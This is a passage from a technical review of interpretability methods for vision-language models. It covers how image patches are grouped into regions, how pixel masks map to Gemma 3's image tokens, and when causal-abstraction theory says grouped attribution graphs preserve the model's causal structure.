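A fourth method groups patches whose feature vectors are similar. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in VSTREAM, a tool that estimates which image regions support each step while a vision-language model writes out its reasoning.

1. Resize the picture to 224 by 224 pixels and run it through DINOv3, a vision model that learned from images without labels. This gives one vector for each 16-pixel patch, 196 in all.
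2. Treat every patch as a cluster of its own.
3. Merge the two clusters that are cheapest to merge, and repeat.
4. Stop when the next merge would exceed a distance threshold, which Kang and colleagues set at 0.5.

Ward's linkage defines the cost of a merge as the amount by which it increases the variance inside clusters. In its standard form, for clusters A and B with mean vectors μ_A and μ_B,

cost(A, B) = |A||B| / (|A| + |B|) · ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

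The first factor makes large clusters harder to merge. If the squared distance between the means is 0.2, the penalty for merging is 0.1 for two single patches and 3 for two clusters of 30 patches. A big lawn can therefore be split into several clusters even when its grass looks much the same everywhere. Kang and colleagues also constrain the clustering spatially, which normally means that only neighbouring clusters can merge and that two dogs at opposite ends of a picture stay separate.

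Results were most sensitive to the threshold. Below 0.3 it produced too many small regions, and above 0.7 it merged distinct objects. At 0.5 the number of regions ranged from 16 to 128 depending on the content, with a median of 48 for everyday photographs, 68 for documents, and 75 for charts and web pages. Small objects and dense text remained difficult because a region often contained more than the relevant word or item.

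Most of these regions must be parts of objects or pieces of background. When 48 regions share 196 patches, each has about four patches on average, or 2 per cent of the picture, so a dog that covers a quarter of the picture would take up about twelve average regions. Kang and colleagues call their regions semantic, and many probably do follow object borders.

### From a pixel mask to image tokens

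Superpixels and masks consist of pixels, whereas the nodes of the graph belong to tokens. The analyst first resizes the mask exactly as the software resized the picture, and crops it in the same way if Pan & Scan is on. The next step is to calculate how much of each token's cell a region R covers:

c(R, i) = area of R inside cell i / area of cell i

In Gemma 3, each image token corresponds to a cell of 56 × 56 = 3,136 pixels. A common rule assigns a token to a region if the region covers more than half of the token's cell.

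Take a small object of 40 by 40 pixels, such as a tag on the dog's collar. If it sits in the middle of a cell, it covers 1,600 of the 3,136 pixels, or 51 per cent, and gets the token. If it sits on the corner where four cells meet, it covers 12.8 per cent of each. No token passes, and the tag disappears from the graph although it has the same size and is just as visible. Other rules handle this case differently:

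| Rule | Tokens for the tag, centred in a cell | Tokens for the tag, on a corner |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of the cell | 1 | 0 |
| Largest share of the cell | 1 | 0 |
| More than half, otherwise the token with the largest overlap | 1 | 1 |
| Any overlap | 1 | 4 |
| Fractional membership | 0.51 | 0.51 in total |

Tiwary and colleagues use the rule in the third row to decide which superpixels belong to a human mask. They count a superpixel as inside if more than half of it lies within the mask, and if none qualifies, they take the one with the largest overlap. This rule keeps the tag but assigns it a token that is 87 per cent other content. The any-overlap rule assigns it four tokens, whose combined area is almost eight times its own. Fractional membership divides each token's edge scores among regions according to coverage, which preserves the total score. It is the only rule that gives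 the tag a total matching its true area wherever it lies. However, the groups no longer form a partition, and there is no obvious way to ablate 12.8 per cent of a token. The method also assumes that a tag covering 12.8 per cent of a cell accounts for 12.8 per cent of the token's effect, which may be far from true.

Under the half-cell rule in Gemma 3, an upright square with sides below 40 pixels never gets a token, because it cannot cover more than half a cell. A square with sides of 80 pixels or more always gets at least one. Between those sizes, whether it gets one depends on its position. Shape also matters. A straight lead 10 pixels wide never covers more than a quarter of any cell, so it gets no token even if it runs across the whole picture.

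Large objects are not lost, but their size in tokens can change. If the same 448 by 448 object is offset by half a token in both directions, it fills 49 cells completely and covers exactly half of another 28 and a quarter of the 4 at its corners. The rule "more than half" gives it 49 tokens, and "half or more" gives it 77, while its true area is 64. Exact ties are rare in photographs, but coverage close to half is not, so a small error in the mask can move many border tokens at once.

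The token size causes most of this trouble. PaliGemma's 4,096-token variant has cells 14 pixels wide at the same picture size, so the tag would completely fill at least one cell wherever it lay. For Gemma 3, better masks don't help much with small objects. Tiwary and colleagues use pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and merge any region smaller than 1,024 pixels into a neighbour. At Gemma 3's resolution, that limit corresponds to 28 by 28 pixels, a quarter of a token's area, so their segmenter can keep regions that the half-cell rule would remove.

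DINOv3 clusters have a milder form of the same problem, because 14 patches across the picture don't line up with 16 tokens. Kang and colleagues align the feature map with the resolution of the model's encoder before clustering. For Gemma 3, an analyst could resize the picture to 256 by 256 pixels for DINOv3, which gives a 16 by 16 grid of patches, one per token.

Overlaps between masks are easiest to resolve at the pixel level, before the analyst maps the masks to tokens. If the analyst applies the half-cell rule separately to overlapping masks, one token can be assigned to both the collar and the dog. Assigning each pixel to exactly one region first prevents this, because at most one region can then cover more than half of a cell. Sometimes no region does, for example when the dog covers 40 per cent of a cell, the sofa 35 and the rug 25. The token then goes to the region with the largest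 share, here the dog, although 60 per cent of the cell shows something else.

Pixels that belong to no mask are safer in a separate region, preferably split into connected pieces, because a single "background" node could combine the sky, a road sign and part of a person the segmenter missed. Tiwary and colleagues instead add small leftover areas to a neighbouring region. That is sensible for segmentation, where every pixel needs a label, but in a causal graph it would put, for example, a strip of wall in the node for a dog.

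All of this assumes that each token has a fixed cell. Some models use a resampler, which can mix information from the whole picture into each token it outputs, so those tokens have no cell for a mask to cover. Kang and colleagues say that Qwen3-VL, one of the models they tested, uses a resampler. If that is accurate, their region maps for this model need more justification than they give.

### Human objects and the model's own groups

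Masks from annotators and from SAM follow objects and parts as people see them, while superpixels follow colours. DINOv3 clusters follow the representations of a separate network, so they don't match human labels and may not match the groupings of the model under study. To get that model's own grouping, an analyst has to use its activations or attention.

*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) clusters image patches into connected regions in models from the Qwen and Gemma families, based on how strongly the patches attend to one another and how close together they are. It uses the regions to train features that stay within them and to add up scores region by region. Because regions differ in size, it divides by the number of tokens when measuring how strongly a feature is present in a region, but it sums the influence scores without dividing.

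Such a partition could reveal that a model treats a dog and its lead as one thing, or a face and the rest of the body as two. But in a circuit graph, the regions have no ready-made names, and because attention patterns differ between layers, the analyst has to choose which layers define the borders. Also, if tokens join the same region because they exchange a lot of information, the strongest edges end up inside regions, and the edges between regions look weak partly because of the grouping itself.

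Kang and colleagues ran a comparison that is relevant to this choice, although they didn't design it for that purpose. They clustered patches using features from three networks and tested each partition on Qwen3-VL. DINOv3 scored 0.72, SigLIP 0.65 and CLIP, another network trained on images with captions, 0.63. According to their appendix, Qwen3-VL's own encoder started out as the same kind of SigLIP network, so SigLIP's partition did worse than DINOv3's even though SigLIP is more closely related to the model being tested. They attribute DINOv3's lead to its sharper object boundaries. It could also reflect the number of regions, because the same distance threshold can produce different numbers of regions with different features, and they don't report the counts for SigLIP and CLIP.

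Human outlines have a different weakness, because the evidence for an answer often covers only part of an object. Kang and colleagues compared maps from five attribution methods with human masks on three datasets and found overlaps between 0.19 and 0.27, where 1 would be perfect. In *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe a model that failed to recognise a spoon lying partly under a fork until they removed the head of the fork. A region for the whole fork would have identified the right object but not shown that removing the head was enough.

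A compromise is to keep the object outlines and subdivide each object. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) compares uniform blocks, whole organs and subdivided organs on medical scans. It uses KernelSHAP, which estimates how much each region contributes by switching combinations of regions on and off. With whole organs, the resulting contribution maps jumped sharply from one organ to the next because a single score covered a large area. Subdividing the organs revealed differences within each one while keeping the organ labels. The evidence is a visual comparison on an image segmentation model, not a vision-language model, but the same subdivision would work for a dog that covers 64 tokens.

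### Do semantic clusters beat arbitrary blocks?

VSTREAM provides the most direct comparison of partitions on a vision-language model. Using Qwen3-VL, Kang and colleagues compared their DINOv3 clusters with two partitions that ignore the picture's content, randomly sized rectangles and Voronoi cells. A Voronoi cell contains all the points closer to its centre than to any other centre. The centres here lie on a regular grid, so the cells are equal blocks and the partition amounts to grid pooling. Both alternatives had 16, 32, 64 or 128 regions, while the number of clusters depended on the picture.

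To ablate a region, Kang and colleagues prevent the rest of the model from attending to its tokens in every layer and attention head. The region's effect is the resulting drop in the log-probability of the text the model had generated. Ablating every region at every reasoning step would take too long, so VSTREAM predicts the effects. It averages the attention from the text to a region's tokens in each head, then takes a weighted sum of these averages using learned weights. Kang and colleagues' plot shows the clusters clearly beating both alternatives on the main score, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects. They conclude that regions that follow the content make attribution more accurate.

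The conclusion is reasonable for VSTREAM, but the score measures how well a simple estimator predicts the effects of regions, and those effects change with the partition. Suppose one partition has four regions with effects of 2.0, 1.0, 0.3 and 0, and another divides the same total into 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. An estimator that is off by 0.1 in alternating directions predicts 1.9, 1.1, 0.2 and 0.1 for the first set, which is the right order, so the rank correlation is 1. With the same errors, it predicts 0.80, 0.95, 0.70 and 0.85 for the second set, and the rank correlation is 0. The scores differ even though the estimator is equally accurate in both cases. Concentrating the effects in a few regions makes a graph easier to read, but it doesn't necessarily make the graph a more accurate description of the model's causes.

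The score is a rank correlation with the actual effects, so random attributions should get about 0, but they averaged 0.31 on Qwen3-VL. Region size may explain this. Kang and colleagues add up the token scores of the competing methods within each region, so a large region gets a high total even if the token scores are random, and large regions probably have larger effects too. Size can't raise the correlation this way when the regions are equal blocks. A random score for each partition would show how much of the clusters' lead comes from size, but the published random scores all use the clusters. Direct ablation of visual tokens averaged 0.72 over all models, so the width of the usable range is closer to 0.4 than to 1.

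The number of regions also affects the score. In a separate comparison on the same model, Kang and colleagues replaced Ward clustering with K-means, which divides the patches into a number of clusters fixed in advance:

| Clustering of DINOv3 features | Rank correlation | Drop after ablating the top five regions |
|---|---|---|
| K-means, 16 regions | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| K-means, 32 regions | 0.65 | 0.88 |
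| K-means, 64 regions | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| K-means, 128 regions | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Ward, adaptive number | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Increasing the number of regions from 16 to 64 raises the correlation by 0.10 with the same features. With 64 regions, Ward clustering beats K-means by only 0.02, which is also the difference between two reported results for Ward on the same model (0.70 here and 0.72 in the main results). The evidence that the features matter is therefore stronger than the evidence that Ward clustering does.

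In the last column, ablating five regions out of 16 lowers the log-probability less than ablating five out of 64, even though the five larger regions together cover 31 per cent of the picture on average, compared with 8 per cent for the five smaller ones. The estimator may rank large regions poorly. Large regions may also combine tokens that support the text with tokens that count against it, like the dog whose contributions nearly cancelled.

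The effect of ablating a region also depends on the ablation method. Attention masking blocks access to the region's tokens, but other tokens may still contain information that the encoder took from that region. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) instead blurs the pixels behind the selected tokens and reruns the model on the whole image, which also removes most of the region's detail from the other tokens. A partition that does well under one method might not do as well under the other.

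VSTREAM's comparison doesn't include SLIC superpixels or SAM masks. The closest thing to a comparison of grids and masks is in segmentation results collected by Tiwary and colleagues. Text4Seg has a vision-language model label every cell of a 16 by 16 grid, the same size as Gemma 3's token grid. It scored 67.2 on average, and 74.9 when SAM redrew the outlines afterwards. The 7.7-point gain gives an idea of how poorly such a grid follows objects, although SAM may also have corrected mistakes unrelated to the grid. Again, these scores measure agreement with human outlines, not with the model's behaviour.

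### How many regions?

Chen and colleagues varied the number of superpixels in EAGLE, a method that searches for the image regions that best support a generated caption. EAGLE divides the image with a variant of SLIC that automatically adjusts the balance between colour and position. At each step, it adds the region that does most to raise the caption's probability when the model sees only the selected regions, and to lower it when they are removed. Ranking n regions takes n(n + 1)/2 evaluations, which is 666 for 36 regions and 2,080 for 64.

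They tested the result on Qwen2.5-VL 7B with insertion and deletion scores. The insertion score is the caption's average probability as the regions appear in order of importance, so higher is better. The deletion score is the average as they disappear in that order, so lower is better.

| Superpixels | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.687 | 0.459 |
| 50 | 0.690 | 0.451 |
| 64 | 0.701 | 0.460 |

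Finer partitions improve insertion slightly, but deletion is best at 50 and practically the same at 36 and 64. One would expect smaller pieces alone to improve insertion slightly, because the search can select the important part of an object without its surroundings. Chen and colleagues conclude that finer partitions generally improve faithfulness, but these results give little reason to triple the computation.

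Very coarse partitions work less well. In four example pictures from Tiwary and colleagues, a limit of 16 regions merged the target with its surroundings, so even the best selection of regions scored at most 10 out of 100. The best possible score rose as they allowed more regions. K-means with 16 regions was also the weakest version of VSTREAM. Both results suggest that a typical photograph needs at least 30 or so regions, and documents and web pages seem to need more.

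This is awkward for anyone who wants a graph with a dozen regions, but the partition used for the calculation can differ from the one in the final diagram. Ward clustering produces a hierarchy by merging regions step by step, and nested masks can also provide one. An analyst could compute the edges for 50 small regions, store their positive and negative contributions separately, and then add them up into larger regions such as a dog, a sofa and a lawn. Because sums are consistent between fine and coarse partitions, this takes no further runs of the model. If a large region contains strong contributions in opposite directions, the analyst can divide it again at the next level down. The finer contributions can't be recovered from a graph that stores only twelve totals.

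## Under what conditions does a grouped graph keep the causal structure?

A region can follow a dog's outline perfectly and still give a graph that predicts the wrong result when a researcher ablates the dog. The accuracy of the prediction depends on how the merged nodes behave inside the model, and an outline contains little information about that. Researchers in causal abstraction, a branch of the theory of cause and effect, try to establish more generally when a coarse description of a system predicts the same effects of interventions as a detailed one.

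### Intervening before or after summarising

The theory describes the detailed system and the coarse one as structural causal models. Such a model lists variables, each with a function that computes it from other variables, plus background variables whose values come from outside the model. An intervention replaces a variable's function with a fixed value, and everything downstream changes accordingly. A neural network fits this description well, since its activations are the variables, its weights define the functions, and the picture and the prompt are the background variables.

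Call the detailed model M_L and the grouped model M_H, and let τ be the rule that turns a detailed state into a summary. The requirement is

τ(M_L after setting x) = M_H after setting τ(x)

The grouped graph keeps the causal structure if two routes give the same result for every intervention that matters to the question. In the first, a researcher sets the activations of the dog's tokens to x, runs the model and summarises the result. In the second, the researcher summarises x, sets the dog node to that value and reads the result off the grouped graph.

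*Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) applies the requirement to one question at a time, because a grouped model can answer one correctly and another incorrectly. In one example, patients can take two doses of a cancer drug. Wealthier patients are more likely to take both, and the drug helps only them. The grouped model leaves out wealth and merges the doses into one variable, which is 1 if a patient took both. It correctly gives a recovery rate of 85 per cent among patients who took both doses. But if every patient had to take both, only 50 per cent would recover, and the grouped model still predicts 85 per cent.

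They also show that this kind of failure is normal. Without further assumptions, a grouped model that matches everything observable will almost never also match the effects of interventions. A dog node could therefore track a model's answers across thousands of photographs and still wrongly predict the effect of ablation.

Doctors rarely know the true model, so much of the paper is about learning a grouped one from limited data. Researchers who study Gemma have the true model and can use a simpler procedure from the same paper. To find out what should follow when the dog node has a certain value, they pick any patch-level state that summarises to that value, run the model's own functions on it, and summarise the output. This works only if all such states lead to the same output summary.

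### Members and values

Xia and Bareinboim build a grouped model from clusters of variables, which group the detailed variables, and clusters of values, which group the settings of those variables that count as the same. In a nutrition example, they group a dish's carbohydrates, fat and protein into one variable, calories, with the value 4C + 9F + 4P. Five grams of carbohydrates alone and five grams of protein alone then have the same value, 20. The restaurant that served the dish belongs to no cluster, so the grouped model leaves it out.

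Partitioning image tokens only groups the variables. The rules for combining edges give each edge a number, but they don't define the value of a node. If a dog node has the value 3, that could be the sum, mean, or maximum of a fur feature's activations over the dog's tokens. Nobody can intervene on the node until its value is defined. The steering method of Yang and colleagues needs a target value for each feature at each layer and position, so an intervention on a fur feature over 30 tokens must be translated into 30 numbers.

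The node's value could also be the full list of 30 activations. Grouping then loses nothing, provided it creates no cycles, because each value of the node corresponds to exactly one detailed state. Putting tokens together in one node is therefore harmless in itself, but replacing the list with a single number causes problems.

### What does it mean to set the dog node to zero?

Suppose the dog covers two tokens, one for the ear and one for the muzzle. Each token has a value that can be positive or negative, and the dog node's value is their sum. A later feature A takes the same sum as input, while a feature B takes twice the muzzle's value and does not depend on the ear.

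| Ear, muzzle | Dog node | Input to feature A | Input to feature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, −3 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| −2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The instruction "set the dog node to zero" describes all three rows. The differences between the rows don't matter for feature A, but for feature B the instruction has no definite effect unless it also specifies what happens to each token.

If the node's value is a sum of transcoder activations, setting it to zero is unambiguous, because the activations can't be negative and so must all be zero. Setting the dog node to 4 is still ambiguous, because the 4 could be all on the ear or all on the muzzle.

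Xia and Bareinboim illustrate the same problem with a simplified model of cholesterol and heart disease. LDL cholesterol raises the risk and HDL cholesterol lowers it, and each is either low (0) or high (1). If a researcher adds them to get total cholesterol, a total of 1 can mean high LDL with low HDL, which gives a 90 per cent risk of disease, or low LDL with high HDL, which gives 10 per cent. No grouped model can predict both risks from that total.

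Their abstract invariance condition rules out such cases. If two detailed states have the same summary, the model's functions must map them to states that also share a summary. Xia and Bareinboim prove that an exact grouped model exists if and only if the detailed model, or another with the same causal behaviour, satisfies this condition.

The edges of an attribution graph are linear, so checking the condition means comparing weights. If the dog node's value is a weighted sum of its members, that value determines the dog's contribution to a later node only if the later node weights the members in the same proportions. Feature A's weights of 1 and 1 match those proportions, but feature B's weights of 0 and 2 don't. The dog node therefore needs two numbers for both features, as many as it has tokens. In general, a node needs as many numbers as there are linearly independent patterns of weights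 among the nodes that read from it. For one feature on a dog of 64 tokens, this could be anything from 1 to 64, depending on how differently later nodes weight the ear, the muzzle and the back.

Sometimes summarising the same members differently removes the ambiguity. In the cholesterol model, Xia and Bareinboim use the difference, LDL − HDL, as the group's value. "Both low" and "both high" then have the same value, which is correct because both carry a 10 per cent risk. They caution that continuous variables, such as a network's activations, would need more care than this yes-or-no example. For a dog, the equivalent might be to weight its tokens by their effect on the answer, though weights that suit the answer "dog" may well be wrong for "brown".

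### Summaries that lose information

Representing all of a dog's patches with a single number will usually violate the condition. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) extend the theory to such cases in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*. They treat an intervention on a grouped node as a random draw from the detailed settings that match it, with probabilities that depend on how often each setting occurs given the node's causes.

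Their main example has two insurance companies that sell two cheap plans and one expensive one. Insurers approve 90 per cent of claims under the first cheap plan and 10 per cent under the second. If an analyst merges these two plans into a single "cheap" category, the effect of buying a cheap plan depends on which company sells it. One company sells the first and second plans in a ratio of 4 to 1, so its expected approval rate for cheap plans is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The other sells them in a ratio of 1 to 4, which gives 0.26.

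The grouped graph therefore needs extra edges. In the detailed model, the company affects a claim only through the plan. In the grouped model, the company also needs an edge to the claim, because the company's name gives some of the information that the label "cheap" leaves out. In general, every cause of a lossy node gets an edge to each of that node's effects. Any two effects of the same lossy node also get a link that marks a hidden common cause.

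Suppose the lawn node in layer 5 of a region graph affects the dog node in layer 12, which affects the answer. If one number can't adequately describe the dog's tokens, the graph needs an extra edge from the lawn to the answer, even if the model has no direct connection between them. Readers could easily mistake this edge for a direct connection. But without it, the graph would wrongly imply that the lawn makes no difference to the answer once the dog node's value is fixed.

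Xia and Bareinboim tested the extra edge on coloured pictures of handwritten digits. The digit affects the picture, the picture determines a colour label, and the grouped node records only whether the picture is light or dark. A model without an edge from the digit to the label failed to learn the correct effect, even with more samples. With the edge, the error fell as samples were added and was lower than that of a model that used the full pictures.

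In a vision-language model, activation patching can serve as the random draw. To set the dog node to 4, a researcher could collect photographs in which the node has the value 4, copy the activations of their dog tokens into the model's run on the current picture, one photograph at a time, and average the results. The dogs must cover matching tokens, or the researcher needs a rule for pairing the tokens. The average describes the effect of typical dogs and may be far from the result for any particular dog, just as 0.74 isn't the approval rate of either cheap plan in the insurance example.

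### Keeping the whole list

Climate scientists have a similar problem when they study whether sea surface temperatures across the Pacific affect air pressure over the Atlantic, because each of these is a grid of many measurements. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (Ninad, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) compares three approaches: treating every grid cell as a separate variable, reducing each grid to something simpler such as its average, and keeping each grid as one variable whose value is the full list of measurements. Ninad, Wahl and colleagues favour the full list when there is enough data for reliable statistical tests.

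A popular way to reduce a field is to keep only its first principal component, the weighted combination of cells that varies most. Ninad and colleagues point out that the dominant causal link between two fields may run between their second components, in which case the reduced graph misses it.

The same could happen to a dog node, because how much a component varies across pictures is a poor guide to how later layers use it. Suppose fur brightness varies a lot between photographs and ear position varies little, but the model's answer depends only on the ears. The first principal component of the node's activations would mostly reflect brightness, and the edge from the dog to the answer would largely disappear.

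In simulations, Ninad and colleagues used a standard algorithm to infer causal graphs from the average of each group's variables, from their first principal component, and from the full list of variables. Averages did worse than full lists as positive and negative effects became more evenly balanced, because these effects cancel when averaged. First components did worse when they had less weight in the simulated mechanism, but full lists did not.

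Reducing a list to one number can also create a false link. To adapt one of their examples, suppose the dog node contains tokens a and b, and two later features both read a + 2b, each with some unrelated variation of its own. Neither feature affects the other, and the values of a and b fully explain their correlation. If the node records only a + b, part of the correlation is left unexplained, so the features seem connected. Xia and Bareinboim's rules cover this case with a hidden-common-cause link. The false link disappears if the node records a + 2b instead.

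Ninad and colleagues also propose a way to notice lost links without knowing the true graph. The algorithm builds a graph from the reduced variables and records every independence it finds, such as "the dog's average is unrelated to the answer". The researcher then tests the same statement on the full lists. The score is

c_ind = confirmed independences / all independences found

A score of 1 means that every independence also holds for the full lists. In simulations with averages, the score fell along with the share of true links that the algorithm recovered. A companion score does the same for dependences and can reveal false links, but checking every dependence takes too many tests to be practical. A procedure called Adag adjusts the summary until the chosen score reaches a set level. An analyst of region graphs could similarly store more numbers for each region or split regions.

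These scores rely on passive observation because researchers cannot intervene on the Pacific, so Ninad and colleagues accept a lower standard. They argue that total cholesterol may be useless for predicting the effects of interventions but can still help researchers find out whether cholesterol, treated as a pair of numbers, affects the heart. For a neural network, such a score would be a preliminary check at most, since researchers can intervene directly. The method also assumes that each list has an independent source of random variation. In a network that runs without added noise, all variation comes from the input, so the independence tests could give misleading results.

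### Credit along a path

Merging can also shift credit from one source to another, even when every merged edge is a correct sum. Suppose an image shows a dog, a lawn and a person, and m1 and m2 are two middle-layer nodes on the person's tokens. The dog sends 4 to m1, and the lawn sends 4 to m2. Then m1 sends 5 to the output, and m2 sends nothing.

A source's credit is its share of a middle node's input, multiplied by what that node sends on. This is a simple version of the influence score that Ameisen and colleagues use for pruning. The dog provides all of m1's input and gets a credit of 5, while the lawn gets 0. If the analyst merges m1 and m2 into a "person" node, that node receives 4 from the dog and 4 from the lawn and sends 5 to the output. Each source now provides half of the merged node's input, so each gets a credit of 2.5. If the middle nodes pass on their input proportionally, ablating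 the dog lowers the output by 5, but the grouped graph predicts a drop of 2.5.

To find out when this error disappears, let a(s,m) be what source s sends to member m, n(m) everything that m receives, and b(m) what m sends to the output. None of these is negative, and every n(m) is above zero. The two credits are

true(s) = Σ_m a(s,m) · b(m) / n(m)

grouped(s) = Σ_m a(s,m) · Σ_m b(m) / Σ_m n(m)

The two formulas agree if all members receive from the sources in the same proportions. Then a(s,m) = p(s) · n(m), where p(s) is the share from source s, and both formulas reduce to p(s) · Σ_m b(m).

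The two formulas also agree if every member passes on the same multiple k of what it receives. Then b(m) = k · n(m), and both formulas reduce to k · Σ_m a(s,m). k can be above 1 because a node's outgoing weight can amplify its input.

| Case | Dog to m1, m2 | Lawn to m1, m2 | m1, m2 to output | True credit (dog, lawn) | Grouped credit (dog, lawn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 5, 0 | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |
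| Same proportions received | 3, 6 | 1, 2 | 5, 0 | 3.75, 1.25 | 3.75, 1.25 |
| Same share passed on | 4, 0 | 0, 2 | 6, 3 | 6, 3 | 6, 3 |
| Neither, but close | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 2 | 2.75, 2.25 | 2.5, 2.5 |

The total credit is right in every row, so checking that the grouped graph still adds up to the output won't reveal the error.

Either condition is sufficient, but neither is necessary. Let p(s,m) be the share of m's input that comes from s, k(m) the share that m passes on, and p̄(s) and k̄ the same shares for the whole group. The error is then

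true(s) − grouped(s) = Σ_m n(m) · [p(s,m) − p̄(s)] · [k(m) − k̄]

This is a weighted covariance, which is large when the members that receive most from a source also pass on unusually much or unusually little. In the original example, m1 contributes 4 × 0.5 × 0.625 = 1.25 to the error and m2 contributes the same amount, which gives the missing 2.5. Terms with opposite signs can also cancel by coincidence, making the error zero even when neither condition holds.

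The two conditions make the merged node reliable under different interventions. If all members pass on the same share, the output depends only on their sum, as the abstract invariance condition requires for this node, so it doesn't matter which members an intervention changes to produce that sum. If the members only receive input in the same proportions, changing a source can't alter the balance between them, but intervening on a member directly can. In the "same proportions" row, ablating m1 removes all 5 from the output and ablating m2 removes nothing, a difference the merged node can't represent.

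If all members of each group receive from the earlier groups in the same proportions, the argument about proportions can be applied at each step, so the grouped credits are exact for paths of any length. The formulas don't carry over to edges with mixed signs, because a node's total input could then be close to zero and shares of it would mean little.

Two neighbouring tokens in the middle of a lawn may come close to meeting these conditions, since they probably receive similar information and later layers are unlikely to process them differently. A token on the dog's ear and one on its collar are less likely to meet them, and a mask that puts both in one region is not evidence either way.

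### Cycles between regions

Xia and Bareinboim also require that the groups can be ordered so that influence runs only from earlier groups to later ones. Before grouping, a neural network's nodes have such an order because each layer feeds the next, but merging nodes across layers can destroy it. Suppose the dog's tokens in layer 5 influence the lawn's tokens in layer 10, which influence the dog's tokens in layer 15. If the analyst merges each region's tokens across all layers, the dog and lawn supernodes influence each other, forming a cycle.

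The merged graph then contains paths that don't exist in the model. Suppose the input sends 4 units to the dog node in layer 5, which supplies all of the input to the lawn node in layer 10. The lawn node sends 4 units to the dog node in layer 15, and only that dog node feeds the answer. In the model, all the credit passes through the lawn exactly once. In the merged graph, the single dog node receives half its units from the input and half from the lawn. Multiplying the shares along each path gives half the credit to the path that skips the lawn, a quarter to the path that passes through it once, and a quarter to paths that pass through it two or more times.

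Interventions also become unclear, because "ablate the dog" could mean ablating it at layer 5, at layer 15 or at both. In this example, each of these three ablations removes all the influence that reaches the answer by this route, so adding the separate effects of the two layers would count that influence twice.

Grouping causes a problem when a path leaves the merged node and comes back. An edge straight from the dog in layer 5 to the dog in layer 15 is harmless by comparison, because it stays inside the node. Ninad and colleagues likewise allow cycles within a vector but not between vectors.

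Such routes are common in Gemma 3 because its image tokens attend to one another in both directions. Information can move from the dog to the lawn in one layer and back in the next. In a text model whose tokens attend only to earlier ones, two separate runs of consecutive words can't form a cycle, even if the analyst merges each run across all layers, because information can't flow back to the earlier run.

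The safe solution is to group only within layers. Features in the same layer of an attribution graph have no edges between them, so all edges run from earlier layers to later ones and cycles can't occur. However, this makes the graph larger. If all features in each of twelve regions are merged within each of the 34 layers, the graph has 408 nodes and up to 80,784 edges, compared with 12 nodes and up to 144 edges when they are also merged across layers.

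Merging layers in small blocks doesn't reliably solve this. Even with blocks of two layers, the dog in layer 12 can influence the lawn in layer 13 while the lawn in layer 12 influences the dog in layer 13, which creates a cycle between the merged dog and lawn nodes. A practical compromise is to merge layers only where the graph contains no such cycle. Software can check this quickly by trying to order the groups so that every edge points forward. If the analyst has already pruned the graph, though, the check covers only the remaining edges and could miss a cycle made of many weak edges. An analyst can also keep the layers separate when calculating credits and interventions, and merge them only for the final drawing.

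### Exact, approximate and single-input preservation

A grouped graph can preserve the model's causal structure in several senses. The weakest applies to one image and one prompt, with the model linearised as in the graphs of Yang and colleagues. In that case, summing the edges by region leaves each node's total input unchanged. This is true for any partition, including a random one, so it is not evidence that the regions are well chosen.

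It also does not guarantee a correct prediction for an intervention on the same picture. Suppose a feature receives 5 from the dog, 4 from the lawn and −6 from a wall, for a total of 3. Removing the dog lowers the total to −2, which the real threshold turns into 0, so the feature's activation falls by 3 although the dog's edge was 5. The attention weights may also change when the dog is removed.

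Exact preservation is a much stronger claim. It requires that intervening and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then intervening, for every input and every intervention in a stated set. A node that keeps the full list of its members' activations can meet this standard, and so can a group whose members all have the same effect on each later node. The claim must also specify which detailed model is preserved, because a grouped graph may exactly match the linearised graph but differ from the replacement model that contains the transcoders, and differ even more from the original Gemma.

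Between these two is approximate preservation, which allows the routes to differ by a limited amount. One way to measure the difference is

error = average of | τ(M_L after setting x) − (M_H after setting τ(x)) |

where the average runs over a chosen set of pictures and interventions. The choice of set matters a great deal. A graph may predict the removal of whole regions well and fail when a researcher changes only the dog's ears, because region-level ablation never tests how the members differ.

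Rare failures can also be hard to see in an average. If a grouped graph is exact for 95 of 100 pictures and off by 5 for the rest, its average error is only 0.25, so the largest error is worth reporting too. How much error is acceptable depends on the question. The credits in the "neither, but close" row of the table are also off by 0.25. This hardly matters for a rough estimate of the dog's contribution, but it is enough to turn the dog's lead over the lawn into a tie.

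## When does one group hide several mechanisms, and does grouping by function help?

The tokens of one dog can help a vision-language model answer many questions: what the animal is, what colour it is, how many there are and where it stands. The features behind these answers share an outline, so a region graph puts them in one node. With invented contributions from a single layer, the result looks like this:

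| Features at the dog's tokens | "dog" | "brown" | "one" | "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Count | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Merged dog node | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The bottom row correctly shows how much removing every feature at the dog's tokens lowers each answer in the linearised model. But it doesn't show that a researcher could remove the colour features and leave "dog" untouched. A single node is enough to find out whether an answer came from the dog or the sofa, but not why a model names the animal correctly and gets its colour wrong.

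This is less of a problem in an attribution graph for a single question, because the analyst traces the graph back from likely answers, and pruning removes most features that affect only other answers. If the model answers "brown", the count and position features will mostly drop out. But pruning can't remove a second route to the same answer. The model might answer "brown" because some features at the dog's tokens respond to brown fur, or because others respond to a breed that is usually brown. Both routes start inside the dog's outline and end at the same word, but only the first would give the right answer for a dog dyed pink.

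Features that support and oppose the same answer can also fall in the same image region. In text models, *ADAG* often finds features that draw on similar input words but push the output in opposite directions. Storing a region's positive and negative contributions separately shows that they conflict, but not which features are responsible.

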